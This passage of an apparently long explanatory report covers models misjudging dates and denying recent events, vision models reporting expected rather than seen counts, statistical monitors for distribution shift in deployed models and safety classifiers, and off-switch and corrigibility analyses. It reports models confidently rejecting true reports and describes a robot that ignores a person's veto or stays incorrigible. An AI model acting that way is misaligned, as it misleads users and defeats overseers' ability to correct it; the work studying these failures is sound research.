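The simplest remedy is to put the date in the prompt. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company does this in its Claude apps but not for developers who use its programming interface. Those developers have to add the date themselves. The date is clearly worth including, but Gemini's reasoning shows that a model can interpret it as part of a fiction. The date also provides no information about recent events, so a model given the date January 2026 would still have had no particular basis for predicting the capture of a president.

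Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), which reproduces the July 2026 system prompt, gives the end of May 2026 as the limit of the model's reliable knowledge. The prompt tells the model to answer as a well-informed person from that month would if talking to someone today, and neither to confirm nor to deny later claims that it can't check. This policy seems right to me for the Maduro question, where a model without search should have answered that it could not know.

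 No published test seems to measure how well the model follows the instruction.

The same prompt also includes a notice telling Claude not to deny that, in June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for almost three weeks. An earlier prompt, for Opus 4.6, had to state that Donald Trump was president. Willison (2026) explains in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that the model would otherwise have denied it, partly because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the statement for Opus 4.7, which had newer training data. Such notices and newer data correct individual facts, but each new model's knowledge soon becomes outdated.

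Searching by default would have prevented the plain denials of Maduro's capture. Because searching takes time and computing power, companies use automatic rules to decide which questions need it. But a model that assumes the wrong date may not search when it should. A rule that does not depend on the model's confidence would be safer, such as one that triggers a search for any question about an officeholder or a reported event.

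Developers can also tell a model to trust the context it is given. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may fall back on its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, and suggests stating that the supplied context is the only source of truth. This suits a company that has checked its documents, but a public chatbot with the same instruction would accept false reports as well as true ones.

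A developer could address the prior most directly by fine-tuning the model on conversations that are dated months or years after its cutoff and mention unfamiliar events, and rewarding it for searching or withholding judgement. Some of the events would have to be false, or the model would learn to believe everything. The Stanford results are modestly encouraging, since fine-tuning reliably changed the year the model stated and, for some nearby target years, the year implied by its verb tenses. But there appears to be no public experiment on whether such training reduces denials, and no measurement of how often the models of late 2026 still make them. The reported cases can't be used to estimate a rate, because most date from November 2025 to April 2026 and users tend to publish their strangest conversations.

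## Do models that read images report what they see or what they expect?

A model that rejects a news report is not always wrong, because the report may be forged. The right answer is harder to dispute when a user shows a model a picture of a five-legged dog and asks how many legs the picture shows.

Researchers can test whether a model counts by showing it a picture of a dog with five legs. With an ordinary dog, a model that recalls that dogs have four legs gives the same answer as one that counts them. With the five-legged dog, an answer of four suggests that the model relied on its learned prior, while an answer of three or seven suggests that it counts badly.

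The sorting is imperfect, because a model that overlooks one of five legs also answers four. Pictures with a missing part are a stricter test. A model that overlooked a leg on a three-legged dog would answer two, so an answer of four is much harder to explain as a counting error.

### Three stripes where there are four

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of the time: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The researchers used image generators and scripts to make altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a stripe to the Adidas logo, a leg to a chicken or a row to a chessboard. People then rejected unclear images. The researchers asked the models neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

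All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the expected value. Accuracy on questions about animal legs was 2.12%. The overall average includes yes/no questions about optical illusions, where guessing gives 50%. Without those questions, the average is about 11%.

People who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 94% of the time, while those who saw it for a fifth of a second were right half the time.

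The usual methods for detecting an unsure model would not have worked. When Vo and colleagues asked o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 each question five times, the most common answer made up 93% of the replies on average, and the models rated their confidence at 91%. Asking all five models to double-check raised accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points. When the models were shown the original and altered animals side by side, they reported a difference in the number of legs only 12% of the time.

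Removing or changing the background raised accuracy by 21.09 points, to 38.14%, and more than halved the share of expected answers. This suggests that recognising the scene triggers the expected answer.

Among models that reason before answering, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell as it got longer still. The comparison is between different questions, so it doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the drop. Harder questions may have led to both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

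### Where the fifth leg disappears

A model of this kind consists mainly of an image encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model, which processes these together with the question. A wrong count could mean that the encoder didn't capture the fifth leg, or that it did but the language model didn't use that information.

Vo and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model. They made 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs and recorded the model's activations at three stages. At each stage, they trained a probe to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals and tested it on 696 pictures not used in training. They repeated the experiment with pictures of four or five plain rectangles, for which the model should have no expectation.

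| Stage | Four or five legs | Four or five rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the image encoder's output | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Probe after conversion for the language model | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.1% | 100% |
| The model's own answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |

The model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detects. In the table, however, the probe's score drops only about six points between the encoder and the last layer. This supports a slightly different conclusion, that most of the information survives until just before the answer and the model then fails to use it.

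A system can therefore contain evidence of a conflict without reporting it, just as a conflict with a document can appear in a model's reasoning but not in its answer. A developer could in principle compare a probe's count with the model's answer and flag a conflict when they differ. But as with probes for conflicts in text, most flags would be false alarms if odd pictures were rare.

The probe shows that the information is present, not that the model can use it, since the probe learned from thousands of labelled examples. The probe may also have detected traces of editing rather than legs, because the benchmark's image generator draws a normal animal first and then edits in the extra leg. This is less of a concern because the probe did even better on simple drawings of rectangles. But the model itself scored only 65.5% on the rectangles, where it had nothing to expect, which weakens the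 case for blaming its errors on a learned prior. Some of its trouble with legs is probably difficulty in turning what the encoder registers into a number. The model is also tiny, and larger ones may fail for other reasons.

Ignoring the encoder can also be rational. Suppose one dog picture in 10,000 shows five legs, and the encoder's evidence points to the right number 95% of the time. Evidence for five legs is 19 times more likely if there are five than if there are four, but this raises the odds of five only from 1:9,999 to about 1:526, so "four" is still by far the better answer. Four independent looks that all pointed to five would raise the odds to about 13:1 in favour of five. On this view, the model's mistake is stopping after one look when another would take little compute.

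### Separating expectation from poor counting

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, designed a cleaner test. They made 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures, mostly with small counts, and asked 16 models multiple-choice questions with four options. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. With its reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, fell from 96.9% to 47.5%.

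The models gave the usual count in 77% of their errors on altered pictures. Random guessing among the three wrong options would produce it about a third of the time. The models also gave the usual count more often when a part was missing (64–67% of answers) than when the picture had extra parts (22–36%). This is the study's strongest evidence that the models report what they expect, because overlooking a part can't explain why a model reports one that isn't there.

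Alzahrani and colleagues then examined attention, which determines how much weight a model gives each part of its input. In two models, the parts to be counted received 20% and 35% more attention when the answer was correct than when it was wrong. Because this is only a correlation, the researchers also changed the attention weights directly. Models exponentiate attention scores to get weights, so adding log α to a score multiplies its weight by α before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. Doubling or tripling the weight of the relevant parts in selected components raised average accuracy by 3.3 points across 14 open models.

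This is causal evidence, which the probe alone could not provide, that some models had information they did not use. But the gain is small, even though the researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model and specified where it should look, so most of the gap must have other causes. Vo and colleagues also found cases where a model attended strongly to all five rings of an altered Audi logo and still answered four.

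Other changes had similarly modest effects. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, as did a warning that some images were altered. Letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8 points.

Researchers can also hold the picture fixed and change the expectation. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) reworded captions without changing their meaning. One caption describes a girl smelling a mushroom that a woman holds up to her, and the model must supply the last word. With the original wording, the model gave "nose" a probability of 99.8% before taking the picture into account. A new wording reduced this to 14.8%, and the model's answer changed from "nose" to "face". The published cases are selected examples, so they show that the effect exists but not how common it is.

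### Do crops and zooms help?

If a model errs because it looks once and fills in the rest from memory, a closer view of the relevant part should help. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing What Is Actually There* with PriVE-Bench, which covers missing parts, counts, fashion logos, everyday objects and medical scans. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the original pictures to 46.7% on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. On the altered pictures, both models gave the expected answer about 51% of the time, and only about 2% of their responses were ambiguous or noncommittal.

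The averages combine very different results across tasks. On counting, GPT-5 scored 93.2% with the original pictures and 15.1% with the altered ones, but on everyday objects it did better with the altered pictures. The test is harder than ordinary use because the prompts stated the usual fact before asking the question and the researchers disabled reasoning where they could.

Sun and colleagues then gave the models either a crop of the relevant region or the full picture with an enlarged panel of that region. The crop raised GPT-5's accuracy by 4.5 points, and the panel raised Claude Sonnet 4's by 11.8. Even with the better of the two views, the six open models' results ranged from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 0.5. The researchers had already identified the relevant regions, so a model that had to find them itself would probably gain less.

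The medical task uses brain scans from two types of MRI that show the same tissue with different contrast. The researchers cut the tumour region out of one scan and pasted it into the matching scan of the other type. A model that examines the tumour should notice that its contrast doesn't fit the surrounding brain. GPT-5 scored 60.8% on the original scans and 31.5% on the altered ones. On the altered scans, 66.3% of its answers followed the type of the surrounding scan.

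This part of the benchmark is less good at distinguishing models that report what they expect from models that can't read the scans, because the eight models averaged only 53.4% on the original scans. Gemma-3-12B scored 31.1% on the originals and 66.8% on the altered scans, which suggests that it tended to report a mismatch whatever it was shown. The task also doesn't measure diagnostic skill, since no real scanner produces images like the altered ones.

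The enlarged panel reduced expected answers on the scans by 10.5 points on average, but accuracy rose by only 5.3 points. Most of the other answers that changed became ambiguous or noncommittal. In a hospital, an unclear answer that sends a doctor back to the scan is better than a confident wrong one, so accuracy alone understates the benefit of enlarging the panel.

A model may not use its tools when the choice is left to it. In the tests by Vo and colleagues, o4-mini could crop and zoom but did so on only 30% of questions. It was right 52% of the time when it used tools and 25% overall. By contrast, Moondream-2B, a small model whose counting function has to mark the position of each object, gave the correct leg count for 74% of the altered animals. Requiring a procedure may therefore be more reliable than letting the model decide when to check its expectation.

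### The models of late 2026

The 17% average is out of date, since GPT-5 has scored 30.72% overall on the same benchmark and 85% on chess pieces. But the problem persists in newer tests. In *HoloCount* (2026), Kimi K2.6 scored 89.0% on ordinary counting and 48.5% on pictures such as a lobster with one claw.

*DecoyCount* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) provides the best evidence on recent models. The benchmark has 1,586 pictures, and for each one the researchers wrote down at least one plausible wrong count in advance. Each question also has a version with a hint that names the counting rule but not the answer. The table covers the 243 pictures in which a familiar arrangement suggests its usual count.

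| Model | Gave the expected count, no hint | Gave the expected count, with hint | Gain in accuracy from the hint (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 48.4% | 22.1% | 27.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50.1% | 27.2% | 21.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.9% | 22.1% | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 68.5% | 39.9% | 21.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.1% | 47.6% | 18.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.4% | 52.4% | 17.4 |

Zhang and colleagues kept a question only if three earlier frontier models all got it wrong and at least one of them gave the predicted wrong count. So these figures don't show how often the models fail on ordinary pictures, and they can't be compared with the 2025 scores.

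GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on these pictures rose from 37.5% to 64.8% with the right hint. A general request to count carefully raised it to 48.2%, and a hint about a different kind of trap left it almost unchanged at 37.9%. This suggests that the model can often count correctly but doesn't always do so without the right hint.

Greater capability does not reliably remove the bias. Across the whole benchmark, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 was more accurate than the 4-billion-parameter one, but it also gave the predicted wrong count more often (50.7% against 43.8%). But in CounterCount, larger models in most families gave the expected answer less often.

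General tools had mixed effects too. Being able to run code raised GPT-6 Sol's accuracy on the whole benchmark from 27.3% to 35.7%, but Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 32.9% to 31.8%. Adding SAM3, a tool that outlines individual objects, to a Qwen3.8 system that could already run code raised its accuracy from 30.0% to 33.6%. Each result with tools comes from a single run.

Without access to a model's internals, an operator could ask each question with and without a hint and flag a conflict when the answers differ. On the full benchmark, the hints corrected 417 of GPT-6 Astra's wrong answers and made 66 correct ones wrong, so a change usually meant the first answer was wrong. The ratio would be worse on ordinary pictures, where the first answer is usually right, and the operator would have to guess which hint applies.

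## How can a monitor detect the conflict in a stream of deployment data?

A hospital that uses a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, receives new patient data every day instead of having a single data set to check. The model's assumptions may hold for a year and then fail because the hospital has begun to treat a different population. A difference between the data used to build a system and the data it now receives is called a **distribution shift**. A test for distribution shift checks whether the data have changed, not whether a prior was wrong from the start.

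A monitor that runs an ordinary significance test every day and raises an alarm when the p-value falls below 0.05 has a 5% chance of a false alarm each day, even if nothing changes. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% after two weeks and 99% after three months. A stricter threshold of 0.001 only delays the problem, since the chance still reaches 63% after 1,000 days. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, point out that classical change detectors generally control the average time until a false alarm, which allows one to happen eventually with probability one.

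### Betting that something has changed

**Testing by betting** keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit α, however long the monitor runs. The monitor starts with an imaginary capital of 1. Before each observation, it places a bet that would be fair if nothing had changed, and it raises an alarm when its capital reaches 1/α.

With α = 0.01, the alarm sounds when the capital reaches 100. Fair bets keep the expected capital at 1, but it would exceed 1 if a bettor who stops at 100 got there more than 1% of the time. So the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. This result is **Ville's inequality**. Under fair bets, the capital is a **martingale**, a process whose expected next value always equals its current value.

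Suppose each observation gives a p-value that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if nothing has changed. A bet multiplies the capital by an amount that depends on the p-value, and it is fair if that multiplier averages 1 over that range. One fair bet multiplies the capital by 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, so three in a row raise a starting capital of 1 to 125 and trigger the alarm. A p-value of 0.5 multiplies the capital by 0.71. If three of those come first, the capital falls to 0.35, and three p-values of 0.01 then raise it only to 44, which is too little to trigger the alarm.

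This bet loses capital whenever p is above 0.25. While nothing changes, the capital typically shrinks by about 18% per observation, and after 1,000 observations it is around 10⁻⁸⁴. The monitor would then need 123 p-values of 0.01 in a row to raise an alarm. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, but without a better betting strategy, the monitor is nearly useless after a long period without change.

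### Getting p-values from ranks

Most of the earlier checks need a model that assigns probabilities to data. A **conformal p-value** needs only a score for how strange each observation is, such as the size of the model's error, and a reference set of earlier scores. The p-value is the share of all scores, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new score, with ties broken at random. If 99 reference patients all had smaller errors than the new patient, the p-value is at most 0.01.

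If the data are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any rank, whatever the distribution of scores. In the standard version, the monitor adds each new observation to the reference set after ranking it, which makes the successive p-values independent. Betting on these p-values gives a **conformal test martingale**.

The score a monitor tracks determines which changes it can detect. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) scores each input by its distance from the nearest other input, so it needs no outcomes. A hospital could use such a score to notice that its patients had become older, but not that the model had become less accurate for patients of the same age.

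A detected change may also be harmless. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that conformal test martingales do not in general separate harmful shifts from benign ones. In one of their experiments, a shift reduced a classifier's accuracy by more than 10%, but only a small fraction of 50 martingales detected it. They propose tracking the model's losses instead.

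### Adapting to harmless changes

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) keeps the martingale but changes what it tests. In its example of the sepsis model, no alarm is needed if the hospital starts to see more young adults, whom the training data cover well. If the hospital starts to see much older patients than the training data contained, the model may fail. It may also fail if a new microbe makes infections especially severe in children, even though the patients look the same as before.

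The first two cases are **covariate shifts**, in which the inputs change but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. The microbe causes a **concept shift**, a change in that relation. WATCH adapts to mild covariate shifts by giving each reference patient a weight proportional to

w(x) = g(x) / f(x),

where f(x) measures how common patients with characteristics x used to be and g(x) how common they are now. The p-value becomes the share of the total weight that belongs to errors at least as large as the new one.

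For example, suppose 80 of 100 reference patients are young and 20 are old. The model was wrong by at least ten points for 4 of the young patients and 10 of the old ones. Now half of the new patients are old, but the model's accuracy within each age group hasn't changed. An error of ten points has an unweighted p-value of about 14/100 = 0.14, and the bet 0.5/√p would multiply the capital by 1.34. Weighting the young reference patients by 0.625 and the old ones by 2.5, to match the new age mix, raises the p-value to about 0.275 and lowers the multiplier to 0.95. The error no longer counts as evidence of a problem, because half of the old reference patients had errors at least that large.

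Nobody knows g(x)/f(x), so WATCH estimates it by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. The adaptation starts when a second monitor, which looks only at the inputs, reports a change. If the inputs have moved beyond the reference data altogether, no weighting can correct for the move and the main monitor should raise an alarm. The combination of the two monitors suggests a cause:

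| Input monitor | Weighted monitor | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Quiet | No detected change |
| Change | Quiet | Mild change in the inputs, which the weights have absorbed |
| Change | Alarm | Change in the inputs too severe to absorb |
| Quiet | Alarm | Changed relation between inputs and outcomes |

This diagnosis is helpful but not conclusive. If the patients grow older in the same month that the new microbe arrives, both monitors react, and the table lists the change in inputs as the only cause. A weak classifier can also cause an alarm. In a simulated example, logistic regression could not separate the old inputs from the new ones and the monitor raised an alarm, while a neural network adapted to the same change without an alarm.

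### How quickly WATCH detects a harmful change

Prinster and colleagues tested adaptation on a US survey of medical expenses, changing the mix of people after the 500th of 3,000 observations. The model's prediction intervals were supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time. After the change they did so more often, yet the standard martingale raised an alarm. It can grow when p-values are unusually large as well as when they are unusually small, so it also reacts when predictions are better than expected. WATCH narrowed the intervals, kept their coverage near 90% and raised no alarm.

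Another test used brightened images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With the mildest brightening and more than half of the images untouched, the standard martingale quickly raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. With the strongest brightening and only 30% of the images untouched, both methods raised an alarm.

For harmful changes, they compared WATCH with the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which here tracked how often outcomes fell outside the prediction intervals. The table gives the average number of observations between a concept shift and the alarm, over 200 runs. The first pair of columns is for monitors with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The second pair is for monitors that only have to average 20,000 observations before a false alarm, a number that a hospital with 1,000 cases a day would reach in 20 days.

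| Data | WATCH, 1% limit | Loss tracking, 1% limit | WATCH, average limit | Loss tracking, average limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenses | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was more than three times faster than loss tracking under the 1% limit, but its advantage mostly disappeared under the weaker limit. Part of the gain may come from using the size of every error, since loss tracking records only whether an outcome fell inside the interval. The standard martingale was about as fast as WATCH, so the ability to ignore harmless changes barely slowed detection here.

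The first four versions of the WATCH paper incorrectly stated that weighted p-values are independent for any distribution of the data. Prinster and colleagues found a gap in the proof while using Claude Opus 5 to review it, and the fifth version includes a counterexample with three observations in which a bettor can expect to gain 8.3% on a supposedly fair bet. The corrected theorem allows each new observation to depend on which values came before, but not on their order. The covariate shifts that WATCH tests for satisfy this condition, so the experiments remain valid.

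The guarantee has a second gap once WATCH starts to adapt. WATCH then stops adding observations to the reference set, and successive p-values are no longer independent. The guarantee then also requires assuming that the reference set is large enough to match the true distribution exactly.

### When shifted data become the new normal

A good reason to stop adding observations to the reference set is that data from after a change begin to look normal once they are in it. Suppose 100 reference scores all lie below every score from after the change. The first shifted score has a p-value of about 0.01 or less. Once 100 shifted scores have joined the reference set, the next one has an average p-value of about 0.25, and after 900 the average is about 0.45, close to the 0.5 expected when nothing has changed. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar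 and colleagues, 2026) calls this **test-time contamination**. Posterior predictive checks have a similar weakness because the data being tested also help set the standard.

Simply freezing the reference set causes false alarms. With 99 reference scores, a new score should exceed them all 1% of the time, but only on average over possible reference sets. About one set in twenty has so few high scores that ordinary new scores exceed the whole set at least 3% of the time. If such a set is frozen, this higher rate lasts as long as the monitor runs, and a bettor who learns the pattern can win enough to raise an alarm although nothing has changed.

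Shaer and colleagues solve this by taxing every bet. If η is the size and direction of the bet, the multiplier is, up to a scaling constant,

1 + η(p − 0.5) − |η|ε,

where ε bounds the error from using a finite reference set. The monitor gains only if the p-values differ from 0.5 by more than ε on average. At the confidence level they used in simulations, ε is 0.04 for 1,000 reference scores and 0.27 for 20, so a small reference set hides all but drastic changes. On corrupted photographs, their method beat the standard martingale when it had at least 500 reference images.

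Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, remove the tax by working out exactly how the ranks depend on each other. The n reference scores divide the scale into n + 1 gaps. If N of the first t − 1 new scores fell into a particular gap, the next one falls there with probability

(1 + N) / (n + t).

With 99 reference scores, the chance that the first new score exceeds them all is 1/100. If 9 of the first 100 new scores do, the chance for the next one is 10/200, or 5%, because new scores evidently land above the highest reference score more often than first expected. Bets that are fair under these updated probabilities can't profit from an unlucky reference set.

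Kuang and Xia compared the methods on severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The score measured how uncertain an image classifier was, so the monitors needed no correct labels. The table shows how many images each method needed to detect 80% of the changes.

| Reference images | Kuang and Xia | Standard martingale | Shaer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | More than 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
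| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

The bet in this table is that scores have moved up or down. Like the two older methods, it almost never detected simulated changes that were symmetric, such as a wider spread around the same centre. A bet on whether scores fall near the middle or in the tails detected nearly all of them within 1,000 observations. A monitor can split its capital between both bets with little loss, but someone still has to think of the kinds of change to bet on.

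A small reference set also limits detection, however long the monitor runs, because deployment data adds no information about the old distribution. Suppose normally distributed scores shift by half a standard deviation and the monitor has 20 reference scores. By Kuang and Xia's bound, no method that limits false alarms to 5% for every possible distribution can detect this shift more than 72% of the time, even with enough deployment data to determine the new distribution exactly.

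Losing capital during quiet periods makes a monitor slower to detect a later shift. In simulations by Liu, Prinster and Orabona, the method of Shaer and colleagues had a median delay of 24 observations when the shift came immediately and 216 when it came after 4,000 normal observations. To reduce this delay, Liu, Prinster and Orabona divide the initial capital among many bettors, one starting at each observation, who hold their share until their turn. The bettor who starts after 1,000 quiet observations still has about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the original capital. With the simple bet 0.5/√p, that bettor would need ten p-values of 0.01 in a row to raise an alarm, compared with 123 for a bettor who had played from the start.

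In a test where corrupted photographs followed 8,000 clean ones, the method of Liu, Prinster and Orabona detected the change with a median delay of 51 images, compared with 245 for the method of Shaer and colleagues. The delay still grows with the logarithm of the number of clean images that come first, which Liu, Prinster and Orabona prove is unavoidable for any monitor that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

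### Monitoring safety classifiers

Companies use safety classifiers to screen the prompts people send to a language model. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested monitors on four of these classifiers. Two are small fine-tuned models, and the other two, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, are language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

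Leong's main monitor compares the classifier's last 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, rather than a betting method. Each of the 800 runs had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. The monitor raised an alarm in every run, but Leong counts only 86.8% of the runs as detections because in the rest it raised an alarm before the change or on a matching stream without a change. With the 100-score window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts.

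The best settings for one classifier may not suit another. Detecting paraphrased requests took 28 prompts with one of the small classifiers and 86 with ShieldGemma. Detecting prompts with an adversarial suffix, a string of text optimised to fool a classifier, took 37 with the same small classifier and 28 with ShieldGemma.

These delays are probably optimistic for real traffic, which rarely switches from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones at a single point. They also measure how fast a change in scores becomes visible, not a loss of accuracy. When Leong simulated a constant trickle of shifted prompts, the monitor detected 80% of cases only when those prompts made up 20% of traffic. A CUSUM detector, which adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate at 4%, but took about 930 prompts. More varied harmless traffic also raised the main monitor's false-alarm rate, from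 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless prompts came from five sources, including computer code and creative writing.

Leong also tested a betting monitor with the multiplier 0.3/p^0.7. It starts a new bettor at every prompt, keeps the latest 50, and raises an alarm when any bettor's wealth reaches 50/α, or 1,000 for α = 0.05. With the same settings for all four classifiers, this monitor raised false alarms on at most 1% of test streams, compared with 2.0% to 9.5% for the main monitor. It was worse at detecting gradual changes. When shifted prompts rose over 50 steps to 30% of traffic, it detected the change in 57% of streams with Llama Guard and 77% with ShieldGemma, while the main monitor detected it in all of them.

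The 5% limit for this monitor is only nominal, as Leong acknowledges. Ville's inequality requires every bet to be fair given all earlier observations, and he does not prove this for a frozen reference set. Shaer and colleagues had to correct for the same problem. Even if the bets were fair, the threshold divides the 5% among 50 bettors, so it covers at most 50 prompts. A stream of 500 prompts starts 500 bettors, each with up to a 0.1% chance of reaching 1,000, so the limit for the whole stream is 50%. The low measured rate is encouraging, but it makes the monitor look somewhat better than it is because Leong drew the test streams from the same 500 scores that formed the reference set.

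### What these monitors miss

All of these methods compare new data with old data, so they miss an assumption that was wrong from the first day. If the sepsis model has always underestimated risk by ten points, its errors on the reference patients are as large as its errors on new ones, so every rank looks ordinary. Likewise, a chatbot that assumes it is still 2024 makes the same mistake in its first conversation as in its thousandth. Podkopaev and Ramdas observed that the standard martingale did not grow when a harmful shift was present from the start of the stream. A reference set from before deployment would reveal that kind of shift, but not an error that the model also makes on the reference set.

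Such a monitor also cannot judge a single query. The bet 0.5/√p multiplies the monitor's capital by 100 in one step only if the p-value is at most 0.000025, which normally takes about 40,000 reference scores. Even then, the alarm would mean only that one observation had an unusual score. When a doctor pastes a mistaken article into a chat, the article may look like any other document, in which case its score would not trigger an alarm.

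The choice of score can also hide a change completely. Majumdar trained a robot's neural network so that a conformal martingale could not detect changes in the table's colour from the network's internal features. This helped the robot work with tables of new colours, because it stopped relying on an irrelevant detail. But a monitor using those features would also raise no alarm if the network had discarded a detail that the task required.

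Missing outcomes are the most serious limitation in practice. The microbe that is severe in children does not change the inputs, so only the patients' outcomes can show its effect, and WATCH cannot compute its main score without them. If outcomes take 30 days to arrive and the monitor needs 116 cases, a hospital with ten cases a day would get the alarm about six weeks after the change. For a safety classifier, nobody may ever record whether the prompts it let through were harmful, so its error rate could rise while its scores remain stable.

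## When does detecting a conflict lead to safe deferral?

Detecting a conflict makes a system safer only if it changes what the system does. The usual proposal is **deferral**, in which the system passes the decision to a person or another system. Designers can impose deferral by rule, but some researchers have tried to give machines an incentive to defer. That incentive can disappear when the machine's prior is wrong, which is when deferral matters most.

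### Why an uncertain machine accepts a veto

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a person without knowing exactly what she wants. The robot is considering an action whose value to her is U. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce the action and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

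A person who knows U and chooses well will allow the action only if U is positive. Waiting is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0), which can't be less than the value of acting immediately or of switching off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the robot's prior for U is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. The robot assigns a 16% probability to U being negative, and a veto then avoids an average loss of 0.53, so waiting gains 0.083. If the standard deviation is 0.1, a negative U lies at least ten standard deviations from the mean and the gain is practically zero. Any real downside to asking, such as a moment's delay, then outweighs the gain. The last column of the table shows what happens if U is actually −2 and asking reduces the payoff by 0.01.

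| Standard deviation of the prior | Probability of a veto | Gain from waiting | Does the robot ask? | Result if U is −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.083 | Yes | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.004 | No | −2 |
| 0.1 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 7 × 10⁻²⁶ | No | −2 |

The prior doesn't have to be absurdly narrow to cause trouble. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the robot already stops asking.

People also make mistakes. For a normal prior with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the gain from waiting is

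Δ = σ²S − |μ|P(C),

where S measures how much more readily the person allows the action as its value rises, and P(C) is the probability that she overrides the robot's best guess. In the first row of the table, this is 0.242 − 0.159 = 0.083. If she pressed the switch at random, S would be zero and waiting could only do harm. If she simply made the wrong choice a fixed share of the time, the robot in the first row would stop waiting once that share passed 7%.

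A robot is sometimes right to ignore a person who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But the same calculation that justifies ignoring a toddler also leads an overconfident robot to ignore a competent adult. The researchers advise designers to represent uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. The advice is good, but a designer can't follow it if she doesn't know that her prior is wrong.

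### A veto is also evidence about the prior

With a standard deviation of 0.1, the robot's prior assigns a veto a probability of roughly 10⁻²³, about the same as a fair coin landing heads 77 times in a row. A single veto is therefore enough for the prior to fail a prior predictive check.

Ordinary updating leads the robot to a different conclusion. Suppose it assumes that the person presses the wrong button 1% of the time. After a veto, the odds that the action is harmful are still about 1 in 10²¹, so a slip is far more likely. If slips were independent, she would have to veto the same action 12 times before harm became the more likely explanation. Gemini's belief that news articles from 2025 were forgeries could have arisen in the same way.

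A designer could avoid this by running the check outside the robot's reasoning. She could make the robot ask for approval of a random sample of its actions, however confident it is, and compare the number of vetoes with the number its prior predicts. In the first row of the table, the prior predicts about 16 vetoes in 100 requests, so 30 vetoes would be almost four standard deviations above the prediction. The requests have to be compulsory because an overconfident robot would never choose to make them.

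### When every hypothesis is wrong

A wide prior doesn't help if it leaves out the truth. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with a robot that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. Both values of θ are equally likely, and only the person knows which is correct.

In one case in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ instead. The risky action then looks better than the safe one for both values of θ, so the robot chooses it whatever the person communicates about θ. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases and loses her 50 each time, an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. That is more than the 2 she can gain at best, so she is better off without the robot.

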